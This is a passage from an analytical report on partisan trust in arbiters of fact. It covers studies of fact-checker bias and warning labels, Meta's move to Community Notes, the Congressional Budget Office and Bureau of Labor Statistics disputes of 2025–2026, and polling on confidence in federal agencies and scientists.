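
Changing who does the rating can help separate these explanations. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted hashtags supporting either Trump or Joe Biden during the 2020 campaign. Within nine months, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump supporters and 4.5% of the Biden supporters, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Mosleh works. The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, although conservatives had cited such gaps in suspensions as proof of bias.

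If fact-checkers and journalists had been the only judges of quality, their politics could explain that result too. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 970 laypeople's ratings of news sites, first giving Republicans and Democrats equal weight, then using only the Republicans' ratings. The Trump supporters still shared more links to sites that the raters distrusted. Seven other datasets, some from outside the United States, showed a similar pattern.

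Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that people dispute what counts as misinformation. The ratings by Republicans largely but not fully resolve this objection. The laypeople rated how much they trusted whole sites, and a reader may distrust a small site simply because it is unfamiliar, even when it publishes a true story.

Mosleh and Rand, in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (2022), tested PolitiFact's ratings more directly by scoring Twitter users on how PolitiFact had rated the public figures they followed. Users who followed figures with worse ratings shared news from worse outlets, as judged both by fact-checkers and by politically balanced groups of laypeople. This remained true among users of similar estimated ideology. If the ratings reflected only a politician's party, they should not have predicted any difference among those users. The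 ratings evidently contain real information, perhaps with some bias.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studies judgments made by users of X, formerly Twitter, rather than by professional fact-checkers. Users can write a Community Note that corrects or adds context to a post, and X publishes the note only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. The researchers collected 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and estimated each poster's party, mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

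| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that contributors rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all notes rated helpful | 70% | 30% |

Published notes flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. The ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers used only one method of guessing a poster's party, depending on which method they used. The Republican share of flagged posts ranged from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

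The researchers then checked a random sample of 474,394 posts and found that Republicans did not post more than Democrats, although their share had grown since Elon Musk bought the platform. Notes on Republican posts were also more likely to pass, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that Democratic volunteers outnumber Republican ones and pick on Republicans. If that were happening, they would propose many weak notes against Republicans, and the requirement for agreement should have rejected a larger share of those. X's users also wrote many bad notes about Democrats. They proposed 1,011 on Biden's posts, and only 13 passed.

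Critics still have some room for doubt. The random sample measures who posts more, but not who makes more political claims or has a larger audience, and either could attract notes. Contributors also often cite professional fact-checks, so they are not fully independent of the fact-checkers whose bias is in question. Contributors choose which posts to write notes on, so selection could bias these results too, though with thousands of volunteers on both sides it is harder to see how it would favour Democrats this heavily.

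On balance, the evidence suggests that Republicans on social media share more false and misleading material. It does not show that fact-checkers have the proportions right, or that Republican politicians deserve each rating they received. But it does make it less likely that a fairer arbiter would satisfy both parties. If false claims are this unequal, an accurate arbiter will give one side worse ratings, and Republicans who expect both parties to be about equally honest will find those ratings implausible, whoever issues them.

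While Bill Adair ran PolitiFact, which he founded, he avoided saying which party lied more. In 2024 he published *Beyond the Big Lie*, a book whose subtitle includes the words "why Republicans do it more". A Republican who already suspected PolitiFact could reasonably take the book as confirmation, even though the figures from X are consistent with what Adair wrote.

### Labels that work on people who distrust them

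Distrust of fact-checkers matters less because people who distrust them still listen to them to some extent. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) first tested a measure of trust in fact-checkers on 1,000 people. They then pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants saw true and false news posts. Participants were randomly assigned to see either no labels or fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts.

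| | Fall in belief in false headlines | Fall in sharing of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those who most distrusted fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 30 people in 100 would have believed a headline without a warning, about 22 would believe it with one, and about 26 among the most distrustful. So distrust reduced the labels' effect on belief by roughly half, but their effect on sharing by only a third. Perhaps some people who still believed a story didn't want to be seen sharing it with a warning attached.

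This fits the deficit example, in which the verdict partly persuaded even the citizen who doubted it. But the experiments favoured the labels in some ways. The experimenters knew which posts were false and labelled only those, whereas real fact-checkers make mistakes and take days to publish. The experiments also measured responses within a survey, so they can't show whether years of unwelcome labels would weaken the effect. And a warning might work whoever gives it. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on this as mixed, although in one earlier experiment warnings from fact-checkers were better at discouraging sharing than warnings from news media, the public or AI.

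### How Meta ended its programme

Facebook, now part of Meta, began its partnership with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after critics said false stories on the site had helped Trump win. Meta's software picked out suspicious posts, and the fact-checkers chose which to check. When they rated a post false, Meta labelled it, showed it to fewer people and notified users who had shared it. In April 2020 Facebook said that 95% of people who saw its warnings over false Covid-19 posts did not go on to view the posts. That figure has no comparison group, but the company clearly did not think users were ignoring the labels.

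On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States. He said that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that their biases had affected what they chose to check and how, and that too much ordinary political debate had been labelled and shown to fewer people. Kaplan's complaint about selection is the critics' best argument, but Meta offered no data to support it, and Meta itself had chosen to reduce the audience for labelled posts.

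According to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025), Adair answered that Zuckerberg knew the checkers had signed a code requiring them to be nonpartisan, and that Meta had always appreciated their independence until that morning. Meta's American partners had also included conservative outlets, such as a fact-checking site owned by the Daily Caller.

A simpler explanation is that Meta dropped the fact-checkers to please the incoming Trump administration. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison in a book published a few months earlier. When a reporter asked whether Meta's decision was a response to his threats, Trump said "probably". Martel and Rand's results had come out only four months before the decision, and nothing suggests that users had stopped responding to labels in the meantime.

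Readers' distrust still mattered. If Republican voters had trusted fact-checkers as much as Democrats did, Republican leaders would have gained little by attacking the fact-checkers, and Zuckerberg would have gained little by giving way. But a split in public trust probably wouldn't have ended the programme by itself. Meta was free to end it because it alone controlled the labels, the audience and much of the money. Some of the fact-checking organisations, most of them non-profits, relied heavily on Meta's payments.

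Meta replaced the fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes. By September 2026, the program had more than 1.4 million American contributors and had published over 50,000 notes. More than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about 0.036 published notes per contributor and suggests that volunteers may give up if their notes are never published.

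Meta says that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the American fact-checking programme. But the notes mostly cover different claims from those that fact-checkers review. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Mantzarlis was the first director of the International Fact-Checking Network, so he is hardly neutral, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Meta replied that its programme is younger than X's and needs time.

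Meta used to forbid its professional fact-checkers to flag politicians' own posts, but the volunteers who write Community Notes may now do so. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes from the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter were about US politics, and some corrected elected officials. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context.

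The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites media reports that fact-checkers outside the United States kept their contracts for 2026, but with less money. The board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, warned that notes are too slow and too few to deal with harmful misinformation. In September 2026 Meta began testing them in 16 Latin American countries anyway, aiming to eventually replace the fact-checkers there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board objected because notes often rely on fact-checking.

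Other institutions have withdrawn their support too. Google told the European Union in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube, and the US National Science Foundation cancelled research grants on misinformation, according to Axios' *America's fact fight fades*. In December 2025 the State Department told officials who review skilled workers' visa applications to look for involvement in "censorship", which in the department's view could include fact-checking. *Ten Years After “Post-Truth,” Fact-Checking Is “Censorship”* (Molloy, 2026) argues that the word "censorship" finally gave politicians who disliked being corrected an effective way to attack fact-checking.

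Some of the decline has little to do with Republicans. Axios reports that the share of Democrats who want the government to restrict false information online fell from 70% to 58% in two years. This doesn't measure trust in fact-checkers, but it suggests that the side most sympathetic to them has also become less willing to act on their findings. At the profession's annual conference in June 2026, the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, complained of accusations of bias and also said that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business (Jacobson 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

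Russia's state-backed fact-checkers have no such trouble finding support, because they never issue a verdict that hurts the state. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* describes two of them. War on Fakes endorses claims that match the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. The Global Fact-Checking Network has a name much like that of the international association.

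## Budget and statistics offices, and their independence from the governments they judge

Meta could end its fact-checking programme at will because it owned it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics are harder to get rid of because the law requires them to produce their figures and taxpayers fund the work. But politicians choose the heads of both offices and set their budgets, and the figures can help or hurt them. In the summer of 2025, both offices published figures that angered the White House. The president fired the Bureau's commissioner within hours of its report, but the CBO's director stayed in office.

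### How Congress protects its budget office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, largely because President Richard Nixon had withheld money that legislators had approved for fighting water pollution, as The Dispatch recounts. Legislators had relied on the White House's budget office for figures and wanted an alternative. The CBO's staff of about 275 now estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a congressional committee approves.

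The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the CBO's director for a four-year term, and the US president has no say. Riedl's *Republicans, Quit Blaming the CBO for Those Big, Ugly Numbers* describes the director as the choice of the party that controls Congress, which is roughly right when one party holds both chambers. In 2023 each party held one chamber, and their leaders reappointed Phillip Swagel, a Republican economist who had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury.

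The Congressional Budget Office (2026) says it hires without regard to party. For most jobs it also considers whether others would see the candidate as free from political bias, and its employees may not give money to members of Congress (Freking, *What is the CBO?*, 2025). It publishes its cost estimates online, usually with an explanation of how it reached them. But freedom-of-information law doesn't cover Congress or its agencies, so outsiders can't demand the working papers. The spending watchdog Open the Books objects to this exemption in *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), according to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site.

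The estimates are only advisory (Michigan Public, 2025), but Senate rules give them some force. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority, provided they don't add to deficits after the period the budget covers, which is usually ten years. The Senate normally relies on the CBO's figures to decide whether a bill meets that condition.

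### The $2.4 trillion estimate

On 4 June 2025 the CBO estimated that Donald Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House had passed in May, would cut taxes by $3.7 trillion and spending by $1.3 trillion over ten years, adding $2.4 trillion to deficits. It also estimated that the bill would leave 10.9 million more people without health insurance. *The Budget Office says Trump's spending bill would add $2.4 trillion* (Mascaro, 2025) reports that the White House and Republican leaders had started criticising the office before the estimate came out.

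The White House first accused the CBO's staff of bias. The day before the release, Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that no CBO employee had donated to a Republican since 2000, while many had donated to Democrats. Trump had already called the office "Democrat inspired", according to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a 'Partisan' Institution That Can't Be Trusted*. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a right-leaning think tank, reported that most of the staff had ties to the Democratic Party, according to Charlie Kirk's website (2025).

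Philip Joyce, a University of Maryland professor whose defence of the office appeared on the blog Econbrowser, answered that the donors were only some of the people who had worked there over 25 years, and that formal and informal checks keep politics out of the analysis. The donations are still a reasonable ground for suspicion, since an estimate depends on many judgement calls and staff with similar politics might make them in similar ways. But the donations don't prove that this estimate was slanted, and another CBO report from the same day suggests that it wasn't. That report projected that Trump's tariffs would reduce deficits by $2.8 trillion by 2035, even after allowing for their harm to the economy, a finding that helped the case for his policy.

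The more serious dispute was about what to compare the bill with. Most of its cost came from extending tax cuts from 2017 that would otherwise expire at the end of 2025. The CBO compares a bill with current law, under which taxes were about to go up, so it counted the extension as lost revenue. Republicans wanted to compare the bill with current policy, meaning the taxes people were already paying. On that basis the extension cost nothing, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said the bill would reduce deficits by $1.4 trillion. In *House Republicans Dispute CBO's Deficit Scoring of 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, Caldwell (2025) reports that Vought called the CBO's method a "gimmick".

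The two figures differ by $3.8 trillion but describe the same bill. Suppose the government will collect $100 if a tax cut expires and $90 if it continues. Extending the tax cut costs $10 compared with current law and nothing compared with current policy, but the government collects $90 under either measure.

Republicans could fairly complain that the usual method treats taxes and spending differently. Budget law requires the CBO to assume that most large spending programmes will continue past their expiry dates, but not that tax cuts will. But the objection to their own method, which counts an extension as free, seems stronger. Congress wrote the expiry date into the 2017 law, which kept that law's official cost down. If the extension is then counted as free, the cost of the later years never appears in any estimate.

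The parties also disagreed about growth. The CBO expected the economy to grow by about 1.8% a year in the long run, which Leavitt called "absurd". Republicans pointed out that after the 2017 tax cuts, the government collected $1.5 trillion, or 5.6%, more in 2018–2024 than the CBO had projected. According to Freking, Swagel attributed about $900 billion of extra revenue to inflation, $700 billion to stronger economic activity in the later years and $250 billion to tariffs, partly offset by other laws. Joyce attributed the whole difference to pandemic-era inflation, which goes further than Swagel's figures. The tax cuts may explain some of the $700 billion, but it is hard to know how much because that activity came years later, alongside enormous pandemic spending.

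Two weeks after its first estimate, the CBO published another that included the bill's effects on the economy. It projected that faster growth would bring in some revenue but extra borrowing would raise interest rates on the government's debt, and its estimate of the total cost rose to $2.8 trillion.

The Senate's Republican majority then adopted the current-policy baseline. The CBO estimated that the Senate's version would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits compared with current law and reduce them by about $0.5 trillion compared with current policy. The Senate passed the bill 51–50 on 1 July, and Trump signed it three days later. Republican leaders had called the CBO untrustworthy, but they kept its economists and asked them to use a different baseline. Under the usual one, Republicans could not have made the tax cuts permanent with a simple majority, so the estimate did limit what Congress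 could do until the majority found a way around it.

Joyce was most worried that so many of the attacks came from inside Congress. The budget committees used to defend the CBO against presidents, but he found them mostly silent in 2025. He argued that Republicans would want a credible budget office the next time a Democrat was president.

### When the estimates hurt Democrats

Democrats have also attacked the CBO when its findings went against them. In July 2009, while they were drafting their health reform, the office's director, Douglas Elmendorf, told senators that the bills so far would not slow the growth of federal health spending. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suggested that Elmendorf run for Congress. The following March, the CBO estimated that the final legislation would reduce deficits by $143 billion over ten years, and Democrats cited the figure in support of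 it. In 2011, the office found that repealing the law would increase deficits. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker, dismissed the finding, saying that the CBO was entitled to its opinion.

The minimum wage caused similar arguments. In 2014 the CBO estimated that raising it to $10.10 an hour would lift about 900,000 people out of poverty but eliminate about 500,000 jobs. Barack Obama's economists disputed the job losses and welcomed the poverty estimate. In 2021 the office estimated that a $15 minimum would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and add $54 billion to deficits. Bernie Sanders, the new chairman of the Senate budget committee, said he found the deficit figure hard to understand, but he was pleased with it because an effect on the budget might have let Democrats pass the increase with a simple majority.

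These Democrats mostly argued that an estimate was wrong, while Republicans have more often questioned the CBO's honesty. In 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would save $337 billion but leave 24 million more people uninsured. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker, called the office "corrupt", according to Chicago Booth's *What Economists Think about the Congressional Budget Office*. Tom Price, Trump's health secretary, said that the figures defied logic, although he had helped choose the director who published them. Politicians in both parties criticize the office after unwelcome estimates, as one would expect from the argument from precedent, but they don't attack it equally hard.

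Much less is known about voters, because pollsters rarely ask whether people trust the CBO. *Does the public believe in government statistics?* (Frankovic, 2017) found that opinion of the health bill hardly changed after the CBO published its 24 million estimate. A YouGov poll in July 2025 found that 80% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expected Trump's new budget law to increase the deficit. Most Republicans therefore didn't share the CBO's conclusion that the law would do so, but many may never have heard it.

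The CBO's forecasting record is unlikely to win over its critics. The Dispatch reports that the CBO tends to overestimate deficits and that its errors are about as large as those of the White House budget office. Critics can find much larger errors in individual estimates. In 2009 the CBO predicted that an increase in unemployment benefits would cost $39.2 billion, and six years later it put the cost at $64 billion. In 2010 it expected about 21 million people to buy insurance through the health law's new marketplaces in 2016, but only about half that many did. That error made the law look more popular than it was, but also more expensive. Many cost estimates cannot be checked properly, because nobody can observe what deficits would have been without the bill.

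The CBO kept both its director and its role through the dispute. In October 2026 Swagel was still delivering unwelcome news, saying that faster growth alone was unlikely to stabilise the national debt. For growth alone to do so, the economy would have to expand by 5% or 6% a year after inflation, according to *Phillip Swagel says 5%-6% growth needed to stabilize debt* (Rhodes, 2026). His term ends in January 2027, when the new Democratic majority in the House will have a say in choosing his successor.

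The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has less protection because the president nominates its head. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy from the White House budget office, to lead it for a 15-year term. The office had challenged the administration's spending and workforce decisions (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*).

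### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The president also appoints the commissioner of labor statistics, with the Senate's approval. The Senate confirmed Joe Biden's choice, the economist Erika McEntarfer, by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024. JD Vance, now Trump's vice president, voted for her.

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump ordered the dismissal of the Bureau's chief, Erika McEntarfer, that day. Jacobson (2025), in *Trump's baseless 'manipulated' data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer*, explains that such revisions are routine. The Bureau collects answers from employers for nine to 15 days before its first estimate, and many employers reply late. It adds the late replies in two further estimates, one and two months after the first.

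Trump's two main claims against McEntarfer were that she had rigged the new figures to make Republicans look bad and that she had exaggerated job growth before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. The Bureau had overstated job growth in the year to March 2024 by about 818,000 jobs. But a commissioner trying to help Harris would surely have waited until after the election to announce such errors. The Bureau announced this one in August 2024, less than three months before the election, and the other one Trump complained about, of 112,000 jobs, four days before the vote.

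She would also have found the figures very hard to fake. The commissioner takes no part in producing the job estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Reason's *You Can Still Trust the BLS—for Now* adds that more than 1,000 permanent employees work on the Bureau's data, and that outside analysts would notice if its many tables became inconsistent. The Washington Times (2025) reported that William Beach, who ran the Bureau in Trump's first term, called the president's complaints "totally groundless".

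Most Republicans did not endorse the dismissal when pollsters quoted Trump's reason for it. YouGov (2025) found that 38% of them called it justified, 9% unjustified, and the rest were unsure. Among Democrats, 3% called it justified and 64% unjustified. Two other survey series, which began before the dismissal, asked whether people tend to trust federal statistics.

| Survey | Democrats who tend to trust | Republicans who tend to trust |
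|---|---|---|
| American Statistical Association, June 2025 | 69% | 47% |
| American Statistical Association, August 2025 | 65% | 53% |
| American Statistical Association, September 2025 | 63% | 46% |
| SSRS, June 2025 | 57% | 56% |
| SSRS, March 2026 | 50% | 53% |

The first series comes from the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025), which counts people who lean towards a party as its supporters. The second comes from SSRS, a polling company, in *The Public's Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2025) and a follow-up, SSRS (2026). In the same month, the partisan gap was 22 points in one survey and one point in the other. Neither series showed a large change in either party after the dismissal. The clearest decline was among independents in the SSRS polls, from 47% to 39%.

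William Wiatrowski, the Bureau's deputy commissioner, took over as acting head. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the Bureau, but withdrew the nomination that autumn after some Republican senators objected. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had spent a decade at the Bureau, and the Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August. In *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Mutikani (2026) reports that on the morning of the vote the Bureau announced its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

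Mutikani also reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data. The Bureau has continued to publish bad news, including months of job losses and a jump in inflation. Its data may be getting worse because it lacks staff and money. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has reduced the sample used for the consumer price index, and a government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October 2025. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that this will include statisticians.

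### Putting a price on the dismissal

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy. They used an index of economic policy uncertainty, which rises when newspapers publish more articles about it. The index averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week beginning that day.

Some of the rise had other causes. The researchers compared earlier job reports and found that large revisions usually come with slightly more uncertainty. Adjusting for this lowered the figure to 118 points. Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had also announced her resignation that afternoon. The researchers searched Google News and tried two ways of dividing up the articles to separate the dismissal from her resignation and other news.

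| Share of the rise assigned to the dismissal | Points on the index | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 118 | $104 billion |
| 70%, McEntarfer's share of articles naming her or Kugler | 83 | $73 billion |
| 19%, the share of articles mentioning "uncertainty" that also name McEntarfer or the Bureau | 22 | $19 billion |

They converted points into money using earlier research, which linked a 90-point rise in the monthly index to a 1.1% fall in industrial production. At that rate, a 22-point rise would reduce output by about 0.27%. Since they measured only one week, they multiplied this by 12/52, the share of a month that a week represents. The result is 0.06% of a $31 trillion economy, or $19 billion. They prefer this estimate, which is their lowest. It is more than 25 times the Bureau's annual budget of $704 million.

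The news counts are the weakest part of the method. They weight every article equally, though one article about tariffs may frighten investors more than three about a dismissed official. This was a problem that week because Trump had announced new tariffs on dozens of countries the evening before the dismissal. The lowest estimate allows for other news, but only by assuming that each subject caused uncertainty in proportion to its coverage. It also rests on just 47 of 253 articles, and some of the 47 may have been about the weak job figures rather than the dismissal.

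Other steps are debatable too. The researchers applied an effect on industrial production to the whole economy, which is mostly services. They also assumed that uncertainty rose for a week, whereas a month would make their preferred figure $84 billion. The study measures newspaper coverage of uncertainty rather than trust, and the surveys found no collapse in trust that August. Groshen, a co-author, had publicly condemned the dismissal. The dismissal probably did some economic damage, but the true figure could be well outside their range.

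### Trust that follows control

The share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in federal agencies for information about the government rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, with Trump back in office. The Democratic share fell from 72% to 41%. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) says in its summary that these people have "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust, but its chart shows that the figures include people with only "a moderate amount".

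| Year and president | Republicans, at least moderate trust | Democrats, at least moderate trust | Republicans, high trust | Democrats, high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Trump | 48% | 56% | 11% | 17% |
| 2024, Biden | 26% | 72% | 8% | 30% |
| 2026, Trump | 49% | 41% | 9% | 12% |

The mistake in the summary matters because Republicans went from little trust to moderate trust, while hardly any came to trust the agencies highly. Democrats lost trust on both measures. The partisan gap in at least moderate trust changed direction and also narrowed, from 46 points to eight. The eight-point gap could be chance, since the poll's margin of error was about six points for each party.

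The gap is wider on some subjects. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same poll that 61% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans have little or no trust in federal information about the budget. For crime, the figures are 60% and 32%.

An earlier reversal in trust is harder to explain by what the figures showed. Just before the 2016 election, almost half of Trump's supporters distrusted federal economic data, compared with 13% of Hillary Clinton's. By autumn 2020, with Trump in office, only 16% of his supporters distrusted the data, compared with 46% of Biden's, according to Marketplace's *How much do you trust government data?* (2020). Unemployment was about 5% at the time of the first poll and nearly 8% at the second. If people mainly distrusted figures that hurt their side, Trump's supporters should have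 become more suspicious in 2020 and Biden's less. Jobs were returning quickly that autumn, which Trump's supporters may have counted as good news, but that seems a poor reason for so many of Biden's supporters to distrust the figures. Civil servants compiled the job figures with essentially the same methods throughout.

In these polls, people trust an agency more when their own party runs the government. If trust depended on the agency's findings instead, it should fall after findings that hurt a person's side, whoever is in power. A change of government can shift trust among supporters of both parties at once, before the agency has published anything new. If trust depends on who governs, the partisan gap should also reverse when the presidency changes hands, while a gap caused by a long run of one-sided findings should outlast several presidents.

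Neither pattern explains every case. Republicans attacked the CBO in 2025 even though they controlled both chambers of Congress, so the verdict mattered more to politicians than who was in charge. Trust in federal statistics did not clearly rise among Republicans after Trump dismissed McEntarfer, although the dismissal had shown who was in charge, possibly because a question about statistics doesn't make people think of the president the way questions about "federal agencies" or "the federal government" do.

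The two patterns can also be linked. Trump dismissed the official responsible for publishing figures he disliked, which gave Democrats a reason to worry about who would control later ones. Democrats could therefore have lost trust in the Bureau even if they disliked none of its figures.

The polls on agencies therefore support the argument from precedent less than they seem to. Its first premise is that people trust an arbiter less after unwelcome verdicts, but the reversals in these polls can happen without any verdict. They do suggest that trust in an AI advisor could split by party for another reason, if people associate the company that owns it with one side. That split might last longer, because elections regularly change who controls a federal agency but not who owns a company.

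### Two offices abroad

The Dutch planning bureau (CPB) formally belongs to the economics ministry but decides its own methods and conclusions. Since 1986 it has analysed party manifestos before national elections at the parties' request. It uses the same models to estimate each manifesto's effects on the budget, employment and household incomes, and publishes the results.

Dutch parties have practical reasons to take part. No party wins a majority, so they have to negotiate a coalition after the election, and it helps if they already have comparable figures for one another's plans. Parties also find an unwelcome result easier to accept when the same office has just given them a useful one, and every party gets some of each. A left-wing party may do well on income equality and badly on long-run employment, while a right-wing party does the opposite.

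Taking part is voluntary, though, so the parties most hostile to established institutions can stay away. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom did not submit its manifesto in 2023 and won the most seats. Critics also complain that parties adjust their manifestos to do well in the CPB's models, leaving out ideas the models can't measure.

By contrast, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, set up in 2010, produces the official economic forecast on which the government bases its budget, and the law allows it to examine only the government's policies. Labour, then in opposition, asked for an independent check of its plans before the 2015 election, but the Conservative chancellor, George Osborne, refused. The chancellor chooses the office's chair, but a parliamentary committee can veto both the appointment and any dismissal, a protection McEntarfer did not have.

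In September 2022 Liz Truss's new government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without letting the Office for Budget Responsibility publish a forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. The government's borrowing costs rose so sharply that the Bank of England had to step in. Investors disliked the unfunded tax cuts themselves, and the missing forecast added to their doubts. Truss announced her resignation within a month and has since blamed the office, among others, for her fall. In 2024 a Labour government passed a law that lets the office publish its own assessment whenever ministers announce large tax or spending changes without asking for one.

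## Science and public health agencies, and the line between advice and advocacy

The Congressional Budget Office can leave decisions to Congress, but part of a health agency's job is to tell people whether to get a vaccine or stay at home. Scientists outside government can choose whether to give such advice, and some have even endorsed a presidential candidate.

A finding is a claim about the world, for example that a vaccine halves the risk of ending up in hospital. A recommendation tells people what to do, for example that everyone over 60 should have the vaccine. It adds a value judgement about how large a benefit justifies the cost and side effects. An endorsement backs a political candidate or party. When nearly everyone shares the values behind a recommendation, as when a doctor tells a patient to keep off a broken leg, it is easy to confuse with a finding and doesn't seem political.

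### Half a century of confidence in scientists

In 1974, American conservatives were more likely than liberals or moderates to say they had "a great deal" of confidence in the people running the scientific community. By 2010, they were the least likely. Gauchat (2012) reported this shift in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, using 30,802 responses to the General Social Survey. Confidence among liberals and moderates hardly changed after he adjusted for differences such as education and age.

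Republicans and Democrats did not differ over the period as a whole, so this early split was between ideologies rather than parties. Confidence also fell faster among conservatives with college degrees than among those with only a high school education. That fits Zaller's theory, since educated people tend to pick up more signals from political leaders.

Under George W. Bush, conservatives' confidence in science kept falling even as their confidence in federal political institutions rose, so control of the government doesn't explain the decline. Gauchat suggests that science had become tied to regulation. From the 1970s, bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency used scientific evidence to restrict what businesses could do, and conservatives' attitudes to science were most negative on questions about its use in public policy. Cofnas, Carl and Woodley of Menie argue instead, in *Does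 Activism in Social Science Explain Conservatives' Distrust of Scientists?*, that scientists caused the distrust themselves, because some fields, particularly the social sciences, took up liberal activism. The survey can't settle this, because it had no question about why people had lost confidence.

The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, objects that one answer to one question can't measure trust in science. The objection has some force, because Gauchat grouped people who had "only some" confidence with those who had "hardly any". According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the share of Americans with at least some confidence stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024, though the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022. Many of the conservatives who lost confidence probably moved from "a great deal" to "only some".

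Republicans and Democrats moved much further apart during the Covid-19 pandemic in their confidence that scientists will act in the public's best interests, according to Pew Research Center figures in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026).

| Date | Republicans, at least a fair amount | Democrats, at least a fair amount | Republicans, a great deal | Democrats, a great deal |
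|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 82% | 91% | 27% | 43% |
| April 2020 | 85% | 91% | 27% | 52% |
| November 2020 | 77% | 91% | 22% | 55% |
| December 2021 | 63% | 90% | 13% | 43% |
| October 2025 | 65% | 90% | 13% | 44% |

The partisan gap in trust can widen even when overall trust does not fall. Between January 2019 and November 2020, the share of all adults with a great deal of confidence rose from 35% to 39%. The gap between the parties grew from 16 points to 33, mainly because Democrats became more confident. Over the next year both parties lost confidence, and the gap narrowed slightly.

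Scientists remain more trusted than almost any other group Pew asks about. In October 2025, 77% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, compared with 75% for the military, 57% for religious leaders, 47% for journalists and 27% for elected officials. Confidence in all eight groups fell between 2020 and 2023, so scientists' own conduct probably doesn't explain all of the decline in trust in them.

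Donald Trump's return to office barely changed these figures. Republican confidence in scientists was 66% in October 2024 and 65% a year later, while Democratic confidence went from 88% to 90%. The partisan gap in trust in federal agencies as a whole reversed over roughly the same period, so most people apparently don't think of scientists as working for the president.

### The journal that endorsed a candidate

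In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the editorial, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, and half to read about the journal's new page design. Participants then rated how well informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature* was, and later rated American scientists on the same questions. Zhang analysed the responses of the 3,885 participants who supported Biden or Trump.

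The table shows how much the message about the endorsement changed the ratings, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person).

| Rating | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
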